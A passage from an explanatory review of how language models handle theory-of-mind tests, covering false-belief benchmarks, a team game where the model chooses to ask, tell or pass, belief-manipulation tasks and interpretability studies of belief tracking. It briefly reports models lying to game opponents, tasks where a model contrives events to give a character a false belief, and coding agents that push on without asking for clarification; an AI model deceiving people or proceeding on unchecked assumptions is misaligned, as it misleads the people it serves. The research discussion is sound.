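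However, the expected answers are debatable. Ullman's version of 2B includes the sentence "John looks around the room", but the new version leaves it out. Both new stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Asking where he "will look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't seen it yet, and someone who has just walked in might well look where he left it. Because there is only one story for each alteration and the right answer is uncertain, the zeros are weak evidence of a general inability.

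There is better evidence that some reasoning models predict false beliefs too readily. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, the older set of Sally-Anne stories. The character ends up with a false belief in some of these stories and a true one in others.

| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
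|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The overall averages were between 60% and 73%, but the models made opposite errors. GPT-4o tended to miss false beliefs, while o3-mini at high effort found them where there were none. More reasoning effort made o3-mini worse on true beliefs, although it made o1, another OpenAI reasoning model, somewhat better. Pang and colleagues proposed that inferring a false belief wherever a story follows the familiar pattern would be a sign of explicit training, and o3-mini's errors match this. They could also come from a general expectation that someone who asks about a character's belief is setting a puzzle.

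### Newer models and the missing cookie

A children's test called the Theory of Mind Booklet includes a story about a girl called Marie and three cookies. The small cookie is on the counter, the medium one on the table and the large one on a shelf. Marie asks her father to pack "the big cookie" for school. A picture shows that he can see only the small and medium ones, so he takes her to mean the medium one and packs that.

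*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered that the father would pack the large cookie. When told that he had packed the medium one and asked why, the models said the large one might be too big for a snack. That explanation is plausible in general, but it ignores what this father can see.

The models may have misread the picture. If they did not identify which cookies the father could see, the error came before any reasoning about his beliefs. Describing his view in words would show whether they could reason correctly from it.

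CoMMET has 591 new stories in the style of the booklet, each told in stages with questions along the way. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right. On stories that a reader can follow from text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% right and GPT-5.4 got 87%, compared with 76% for a sample of people who answered a subset. On stories that depended on a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 got 62.5%, GPT-5.4 got 54% and people got 52%. The cookie example is therefore not representative of how these models compare with people overall.

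Some text stories remained hard. In one, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts that he wants a blue robot instead, but she doesn't hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo thinks she means the robot, so he is surprised to find it in the bag. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57% of stories like this from text and GPT-5.4 solved 48%. Their mistakes came mostly when they were asked to explain the surprise. People solved 25%, though that figure probably rests on very few responses.

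Getachew and Saparov also tested GPT-5.4, using random stories of 100 events. A typical question was where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. For comparison, they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. This question has the same answer but does not mention beliefs. Every model did worse on the belief question, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 scored only 9 percentage points apart on it. The comparison question identifies the relevant event, whereas a model answering the belief question has to work out which event shaped what Bob thinks. Part of the gap between the two questions may therefore come from the difficulty of searching a long story, but deciding which events a person's beliefs depend on is also part of theory of mind.

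GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in Zhang's role-playing study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was still sensitive to changes in format in that study.

### What a failure shows

A model can fail an altered story because it doesn't track beliefs, because it lacks some other knowledge, or because the story is confusing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding one missing inference at a time.

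Pi and colleagues ran 14 transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues 20 times each on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one story, a transparent container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model must complete "She loves eating" with one of the two foods, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
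|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

In their survey, Keller and Eisenmann present this as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Language models have never seen a transparent bag, so they might not infer that someone holding one can see what is in it.

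The results only partly support this explanation. Explaining transparency, the most purely physical of the missing facts, made no difference. GPT-4 improved a little when the story said that Anna looked, and dramatically when it said that she recognised the contents. But that last detail comes close to stating what she knows. Pi and colleagues describe the step from looking to recognising as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. GPT-4 seems to have lacked that step, or at least not to have taken it unprompted.

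The experiment also counts against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching familiar stories. The added sentence improved GPT-4's answers in 13 of the 14 stories, even though it did not make the stories any more like Kosinski's originals. Once GPT-4 was told that Anna knew what was inside, it could usually combine this with her delight to work out what she likes.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that human participants were also relatively unsuccessful with the transparent container. The wording may be partly to blame. Readers expect a story to mention things for a reason, and this one mentions Anna reading the label just before it describes her as delighted. Someone who understands that people can see through glass might still conclude that the label pleased her. A model's low score on such a story means little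 unless people have answered the same story in the same format.

Hu and colleagues raise a more general concern, that the complications researchers add to stories to make models fail can turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning. These auxiliary demands may hide an ability that a model would show in a simpler test. But if testers explain away every failure as an auxiliary demand, no result could ever count against a model. To avoid this, they need to remove the suspected demand and see whether the failure disappears, as Pi and colleagues did.

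Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, did this on a larger scale. They had a language model translate each story into a formal list of actions. A separate program checked whether each action was possible and recorded where everyone and everything was. The language model then used that record to answer the questions. If the model had been failing because it lost track of events, its score should rise sharply.

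GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about one person's actions in a home. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people who act and talk, its accuracy rose from 42% to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 69% and 59% and reached about the same scores. Much of what these benchmarks measure therefore seems to be the ability to follow a complicated story.

Yi and colleagues then examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures. They attributed 13 to mistakes in translating or tracking the story and 27 to errors in reasoning about beliefs, goals or what would have happened otherwise. In one of the 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o inferred that she had been looking for chips, although someone who finds what she wants usually takes it.

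Those 27 failures of reasoning about minds are two-thirds of the errors that remained after the program took over the tracking, not two-thirds of GPT-4o's original errors. GPT-4o still missed about 12% of questions at that stage, so it missed roughly 8% of all questions (0.12 × 27/40) through faulty reasoning. Without the program, it had missed 39% on one benchmark and 58% on the other.

Yet besides tracking objects, the program records what each character has seen and heard, and working that out is a large part of most false-belief tasks. Yi and colleagues count it as bookkeeping, but GPT-4 missed a similar step in the transparent-container stories. If working out who knows what is part of theory of mind, their 8% figure underestimates the share of GPT-4o's errors that came from weak theory of mind.

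### What a success shows

Publishing an altered story makes it less useful as a test, because companies can then train their models on it. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a company keeps adding new test items to a model's training. The model then looks more sophisticated, but its underlying computations stay the same, as when the owners of a multiplication program add each product it misses to its table of answers. Outsiders usually can't check whether this has happened, because companies rarely disclose all their training data.

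New stories offer some protection because a model can't have recalled Adu's flower or Jake's shoe box from Ullman's paper. But it might have learned from that paper, and from the many that discuss it, that a transparent container or a trusted friend reverses the usual answer. If it had learned only this, it could pass new stories with the same alterations and still fail when some other detail changed what a character knew.

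Training on Ullman's altered tests doesn't explain the results of de Haan and colleagues very well. Ullman published all the alterations together, so a model that had simply learned them should have done well on all of them. Instead, the models did well on five but badly on the two involving transparent containers and objects in plain view. General improvement in following stories, together with the doubtful wording of those two items, explains the results at least as well.

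Training on theory-of-mind stories can produce more than memorised answers. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on stories from ExploreToM, and its accuracy on ToMi rose by 27 percentage points. It also handled ExploreToM stories more complex than those in its training. But they warn that earlier attempts to train models on narrower sets of stories had taught them particular story structures instead of the reasoning. Testers would need stories structured differently from the training set to judge whether such training has produced a general ability.

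Users can make alterations that no one has published. Someone who has asked a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet could open a new conversation and give the same account with one extra fact. For example, they could add that the friend had told everyone she would be hiking without a phone all week. If the chatbot still attributes her silence to hurt feelings, it has ignored that fact. If its explanation changes, it has at least used the fact, though it may miss a less obvious one.

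A correct answer can also hide mistakes about what characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet fail to represent that Bob still believes Alice thinks the ball is in the box. Nobody would notice the error unless a later question depended on it.

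Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories. The best model scored about 62% on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and unsupported ones. Models had the most trouble working out which facts each character knew or could infer.

The 62% may understate what the models understood. Writing out every relevant belief is itself an auxiliary demand, and people who follow a story easily might leave many beliefs off such a list. Bawatneh and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the reference lists, after checking its work against human annotations of only 21 stories. Some mismatches could therefore be disagreements about which beliefs were worth listing.

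## From answering questions about beliefs to acting on them

Most of the tests described so far pose questions about a character's mind and mark the answers. People usually use theory of mind to decide what to do. Someone who realises that a friend hasn't heard about a cancelled dinner will ring her, without first being asked what she believes. A model could answer every test question correctly and still make choices or give advice as if everyone had the same information it has.

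Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists who test people assume that anyone who can predict a partner's behaviour will act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't hold for language models, so we may learn little about how a model will act from a benchmark that only tests its predictions.

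### A partner who always plays rock

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, for example, playing paper earns 1 point every round. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a player's average score per round falls below the best possible average. Choosing the three moves equally often earns 0 on average, so it falls short by 1.

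They also had each model predict its partner's next move, and calculated how well the model would have done if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. For comparison, they wrote a small program that keeps a table of past moves and their results.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round if it had followed its predictions | Points it actually lost per round |
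|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B nearly always correctly predicted its opponent's next move, but still did about as badly as a player choosing at random. Choosing among the three moves with equal probability is the safe strategy against a clever opponent, but it misses the chance to beat a predictable one.

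However, the predictions required little insight into a mind. Riemer and colleagues got the high scores with a prompt that let the model continue the record of play, and after fifty plays of rock, the natural continuation is rock again. When they asked Mixtral for the same prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the difference between continuing a text and answering a question about it.

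Playing well doesn't require insight into a mind either. The table-keeping program would treat a slot machine in the same way as a partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour rather than a model of minds inside the player. Good play is therefore no evidence of the kind of causal model that Muchovej and colleagues mean, and bad play isn't clear evidence against one. Llama 3 70B lost 0.24 points a round even when the prompt gave it the partner's actual next move and the payoffs. It had only to play paper when told that rock was coming, for example, so those losses reflect a failure at the game rather than a failure to understand the partner.

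The distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the original, showed the opposite pattern, playing better than its own predictions would have allowed. But against a partner that responded to previous moves, it lost 0.91 points a round, while the table-keeping program lost 0.22. All these models are from early 2025 or before, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The lesson about testing still holds, because some models played worse than their predictions would have allowed and this one played better.

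Riemer and colleagues consider the objection that many users want only an insight and will make the decision themselves. The person with the silent friend, for example, might need only a good explanation of the friend's silence. Riemer and colleagues reply that people usually want a recommendation as well. "Should I apologise?" is a request for one, and an accurate explanation is no help if the model's recommendation isn't based on it.

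### Mary and the mouldy chips

A model can also fail to use a belief when it predicts or judges what somebody else does. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models write 3,600 very short stories and kept the 1,147 that three annotators all judged sound. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model being tested whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. They then tell it that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable.

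| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score 50% in every column. GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know, yet in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she did. These answers are inconsistent, so they count against a theory of mind by Muchovej and colleagues' standard of consistency.

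The awareness scores may overstate what the models understand. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 92% and the 3-billion version only 62%, which seems to reflect how readily they say "no" more than what they understand. Kosinski used true-belief controls to detect this kind of bias, but SimpleToM has none. A bias towards "no" would also lower the judgement scores, though Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models and none scored above 30%. The behaviour scores are the best evidence of the gap because the model has to choose between two actions.

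The models did much better when the prompt included their own answer about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67% to 97% and its judgement score from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 50% to 83% and its judgement score from 15% to 42%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned in several steps about the neighbour's safety and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

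Scores also varied a lot with the kind of situation. In stories about healthcare products, the models predicted behaviour nearly as well as awareness, but in several other kinds of story they predicted behaviour much worse. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more alert when a story involves health. If so, good predictions about patients give little reason to expect good predictions about shoppers or colleagues.

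Newer models have the same trouble with longer stories. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted 500 human-written stories so that each contains a fact the main character can't know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus, who stops beside an injured person deep in the bushes. Mark calls the dog, and the model has to predict whether he will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% of these questions right, GPT-5.4 got 61% and GPT-4o did no better than chance. People got 92%, but only two took part, and each answered 50 questions.

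The models may have been predicting how such a story usually goes, not what Mark would do given what he knew. A writer who puts an injured stranger in the bushes usually intends someone to find him. When Yang and colleagues told the models to attend to what the character knew, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. That fits the idea that the models could often work out what Mark knew but didn't treat it as relevant.

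### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model a player in a game where it has to act on its understanding of what others know. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. They start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. People move objects between the containers and walk in and out, and anyone outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point.

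Before the answer, the model can ask a player what is in a container, tell a player what is in one, or pass. It loses half a point for asking or telling. Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and D then swaps the apple for a ball. If B has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball, because it gives up half a point to gain a whole one. If B had stayed in the room, the model would lose half a point by telling B something B already knew.

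Ackerman used 26 scenarios to test four abilities.

| Ability | What the model must tell apart | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing its own knowledge | It saw everything, or it left while others stayed | Pass, or ask B |
| Knowing a teammate's knowledge | B saw everything, or B left and is now wrong | Pass, or tell B |
| Separating true from false belief | B left but is still right, or B left and is now wrong | Pass, or tell B |
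| Separating teammate from opponent | A teammate is involved, or an opponent is | Ask or tell, or else pass or lie |

A player that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would be right half the time. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and gave each model every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people, recruited through online groups on AI alignment, played each scenario once and did well on all four abilities. They were probably more attentive than average, and Ackerman uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear.

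The game was meant to be unlike anything in the models' training data. Ackerman searched four open collections of training text, totalling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the rules and scenarios. Six never appeared and the others were rare, whereas "theory of mind" appeared more than 178,000 times in the largest collection alone. This is better evidence of novelty than most testers offer, but it covers only the wording and only public collections. The rooms, containers and absent characters also come straight from the Sally-Anne tradition, although having to decide whether information is worth half a point is new.

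Ackerman tested many of the models both with and without written reasoning. Without it, a model had to choose an action in the first token of its reply. Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the four tasks in this condition. The published figures don't quite fit this, since GPT-4o scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77% on judging what a teammate knew. More recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at noticing its own ignorance.

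With written reasoning, even older models did well at judging what others knew, and the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Written reasoning helped most with withholding information. Without it, models tended to tell the answering player what was in the container, whether or not that player needed or deserved to know. Written reasoning also made models more likely to lie to opponents and better at it, though the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

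Ackerman also added events to some of the scenarios. Irrelevant events didn't consistently hurt models that answered without written reasoning, but changes in what the characters knew or believed did. A model that relied only on surface features of the story would have no obvious reason to be affected by one and not the other. This suggests that the successful models were tracking what the characters knew.

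### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model's character leaves the room while the others stay behind. The model is then told that it will have to name the contents of the box. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass. With written reasoning, it worked out that somebody could have moved the apple, so it asked B.

Ackerman counts asking as correct, but asking doesn't clearly score better. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box. Passing and answering "apple" earns p points on average. Asking loses half a point, and the correct answer then earns one, for a net score of 0.5 if B tells the truth. Asking is therefore better only when p is below one half. A player who knew the apple might be gone, but thought it was probably still there, would do better to pass.

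This flaw doesn't explain the models' failure, though. In a control experiment, Ackerman asked six models whether they knew for certain what the container held. They were right 61.5% of the time, not far above guessing. In another, seven models got a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. For the player who had left the room, the list gave the container's contents when that player left and added that things can happen while one is out of the room. Six of the seven models then chose correctly every time, so evidently they would give up half a point once the text stated the gap in their knowledge.

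The same weakness may show up in ordinary work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents given vague instructions rarely asked for clarification and carried on confidently. A chatbot given only one side of the birthday dinner is in a similar position. It should ask exactly what the user said at the table before explaining the friend's silence, but it won't ask if it doesn't notice that this information is missing.

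### How far saying and doing come apart

Ackerman found that models were much better at describing a teammate's false belief than at acting on it. The six models were right 99.7% of the time when asked in words what a mistaken teammate believed. The seven models averaged only 64.3% when they had to use the difference between a true and a false belief to decide what to do.

| What the model had to judge | Asked in words | Had to act | Had to act, given the list |
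|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| A teammate's knowledge | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| A teammate's belief | 99.7% | 64.3% | 97.4% |

The 64.3% average includes one model that did far better than the rest. GPT-5.2-chat, a recent model, scored 98.3%, closing the gap without written reasoning. The other six scored between 53% and 63%, close to chance.

The verbal and practical tests of belief also covered different cases. Ackerman asked the verbal question only in scenarios where the teammate was wrong. The practical test also included teammates who were right, and models without written reasoning were especially prone to telling people things they already knew. A model that always told the teammate the contents would get every false-belief case right and every true-belief case wrong, but the verbal test would not reveal those errors. The comparison is fairer for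 a teammate's knowledge, because both tests used the same mix of scenarios, and there the gap was only about 6 points.

The gap is wide in weaker models even on that fairer comparison. The seven weakest models still available to Ackerman answered 86% of the questions about a teammate's knowledge correctly but chose the right action only 44% of the time. Giving them the list of who knew what did not consistently help six of the seven. They seem to have had trouble using a known belief to choose an action, while the stronger models mainly had trouble turning the story into a usable record of who believed what.

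### Making someone believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual task. The model has to arrange events so that a character ends up with a given belief, rather than work out what the character believes after a series of events. To make Sally wrongly believe that the marble is in the basket, for example, the model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it.

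Slater and colleagues built the tasks on ExploreToM's program for tracking who has seen what. The model can move objects, change them, and direct characters in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. Some goals concern second-order beliefs, and up to three goals can apply at once. The 600 tasks come from setting 120 combinations of goals in each of five places (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception).

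GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Forty people did 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag display, after passing two simple trial tasks. Both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, since producing a false belief requires keeping something from the character.

Each task also had a version in which the model read a story that achieved the same goals and answered questions about it. This table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the counts Slater and colleagues published.

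| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these four models at answering questions about beliefs but the worst at acting on them. Two older Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded at acting on them.

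Even on individual tasks, GPT-5's answers hardly predicted its actions. If its results on the question and action versions had been unrelated, it would have passed both about 269 times, and it passed both 276 times. Slater and colleagues think that training models as agents may have made them better at tasks that require acting. Acting also lets a model choose the simplest sequence of events that works, whereas the questions come with a fixed story.

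GPT-5's success rate varied more between the five places than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1 for people. Slater and colleagues take this as a hint that the models, unlike people, may not be using a single general ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with 120 tasks in each place, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points in someone who was equally good everywhere. The figure for people is smaller than chance would normally produce, so it was probably low by luck.

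The characters in these tasks are also unusually simple. They go wherever the model sends them, they have no goals of their own, and their beliefs follow from who was in the room. Success therefore shows that a model can work out what beliefs events will produce, but not that it can predict how someone will act on a belief, given what that person wants and how much effort the action would take. For example, a friend might understand that a remark was a joke and still not reply.

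Models do far worse at coordinating with partners in a simulated world than at answering questions about beliefs. In *EnactToM* (2026), none of seven leading models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. Gemini Pro got 63% of those questions right and completed 7% of the tasks. Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding other minds. *ToMAS* (2026), a study of systems of several models working together, warns that coordination can also break down because of faulty procedures or misused tools.

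### Does written reasoning count?

If GPT-5 passes when it answers without written reasoning but asks B when it reasons in writing, it isn't obvious which version shows what GPT-5 can do. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that people also struggle to play out chess moves in their heads and may use paper to keep track of positions. We would still say that they understand chess. Muchovej and colleagues don't specify in their definition where the causal model must operate, so the definition gives no reason to exclude a language model that applies its principles in writing.

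Ackerman considers the more sceptical explanation that the model keeps restating the scenario until some phrase triggers a memorised response. Models did better at noticing their own ignorance when their written reasoning used "I" rather than "you", which suggests to Ackerman that this reasoning does more than trigger responses. That is only a correlation, and it didn't hold for models that used "I" very heavily, which tended to insist that they knew the answer.

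Written reasoning should count, then, but only for situations in which a model uses it to consider what people know. Yang and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer reasoning: GPT-5 scored 57% on their stories at low effort and 58% at high effort. Unlike Ackerman, they had every model write at least a short chain of reasoning, so they compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning, not with none. A few lines may be enough to record who knows what, and writing more doesn't help if the model never considers this. GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake had many steps, but none of them considered who knew what.

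This limits how much users can trust the ability in new situations. A request to draft a message to the silent friend doesn't mention beliefs, so it may not prompt a model to think about them. The user can first ask the chatbot to list what the friend knows, what she doesn't know, and what nobody has told the chatbot. This resembles the reminder that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet so much, but it will do harm if the list is wrong.

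The newest models in these experiments are from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generations. Later models may need less prompting, as Zhang's role-playing results suggest, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 still did much better in the role-playing at high reasoning effort than at low.

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model might answer questions about beliefs well but act on those beliefs badly. It may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless something in the prompt calls for it, or it may represent other people's beliefs in a way that doesn't affect its choices. The effect of reminders favours the second explanation for the stronger models, but a reminder also puts the answer into the prompt, where any model that reads well can use it. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to alter a model's internal representation of a partner's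 belief mid-game and see whether its play changed. Van Duijn and colleagues know of nobody who has done this.

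## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief

Better tests can rule out particular shortcuts, such as recalling how a Sally-Anne story usually ends, but they can't identify the process behind a correct answer, as Block's imaginary computer shows. Unlike researchers who study children or chimpanzees, those who have a language model's parameters can inspect and change any step of its calculation.

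A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the activations at the end of the prompt determine which token the model is likely to produce next.

### Reading beliefs and changing them

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations, such as whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In causal intervention, researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing some activations and checking whether its answer changes. They may copy activations from one story into another (patching) or push them in a chosen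 direction (steering).

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story came with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained probes on single attention heads to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a few heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

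Steering activations towards Noor's view alone hardly changed Mistral's answers, even though probes could read that view. Steering towards the combination "Noor thinks so, but it isn't true" worked better. The table shows accuracy before and after this intervention for Mistral and a second small model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Model | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both versions of the same story |
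|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Mistral got far more pairs of stories right, so steering seems to have made it better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek showed no such gain and mostly gave more false-belief answers, which helped with one version and hurt with the other.

Zhu and colleagues also took the direction they had found for questions about beliefs and applied it to two other tasks. Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% when predicting what a character would do, and from 22% to 38% when inferring a belief from an action, though true-belief accuracy on the inference task fell from 91% to 73%. The gains are modest evidence that Mistral's action predictions and mental-state inferences draw partly on the same information.

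### Looking back for the answer

A probe can read a belief from a model's activations without showing how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the process in three open-weight models, mainly Llama-3-70B. They used very simple stories. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

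They proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for the second character, second container and second drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model matches their labels to the stored ones to identify the second drink. It then looks back to that drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, they used another story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is now "tea", and the label that leads to it is "first drink". They copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contained the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which isn't the right answer for either story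 but is the first drink in the original one. The activations at this stage must therefore have contained something like "first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved the word.

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences saying whether one character could see the other. Patching the activations of such a sentence could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink the other character had poured. The model seems to use another lookback to give one character access to what the other knows, but their two-character stories could not show exactly what information it retrieves.

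In these main stories, a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so nobody is mistaken. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families on cases where belief and fact conflict. A typical prompt states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red.

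They found a small part of the activations that controlled which colour the model named. But a part identified using questions about Anna's belief had nearly as much control over questions about the real colour (87–95% of its own range). It stored a colour without specifying whose view it was. A separate component, at the end of the question, determined whether the model gave the believed colour or the real one. Replacing that component with its counterpart from another prompt about a belief always changed the model's answer from "red" to "blue", and never brought in the colour from the other prompt.

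This study also shows why probing is not enough. In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the sentence about Anna's belief from colours in the sentence about reality. Someone who had only run the probe could easily have concluded that the model chooses between belief and reality at the colour word, but intervening on the stored colour showed that the choice happened elsewhere.

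### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

None of these experiments shows whether the model uses this machinery only for tracking minds. Sahin and colleagues tested this by comparing beliefs with two other things that can become outdated, a photograph and a copy of a list in the programming language Python. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers.

| | Keeps the old value | Has the new value | Question |
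|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck before she drives away | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

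In Python, the first command makes a separate list, which keeps the old item. The second only gives the same list another name, so the item changes under both names.

Sahin and colleagues looked for attention heads that register whether a belief is out of date by pairing stories that had the same answer for different reasons. In one story, a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice noticing, so she goes to Elm Avenue. In the other, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it go, so she also goes to Elm Avenue. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the second story into the first. Copying a head that carried only the answer would change nothing, but copying one that carried "her belief is up to date" should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both stories.

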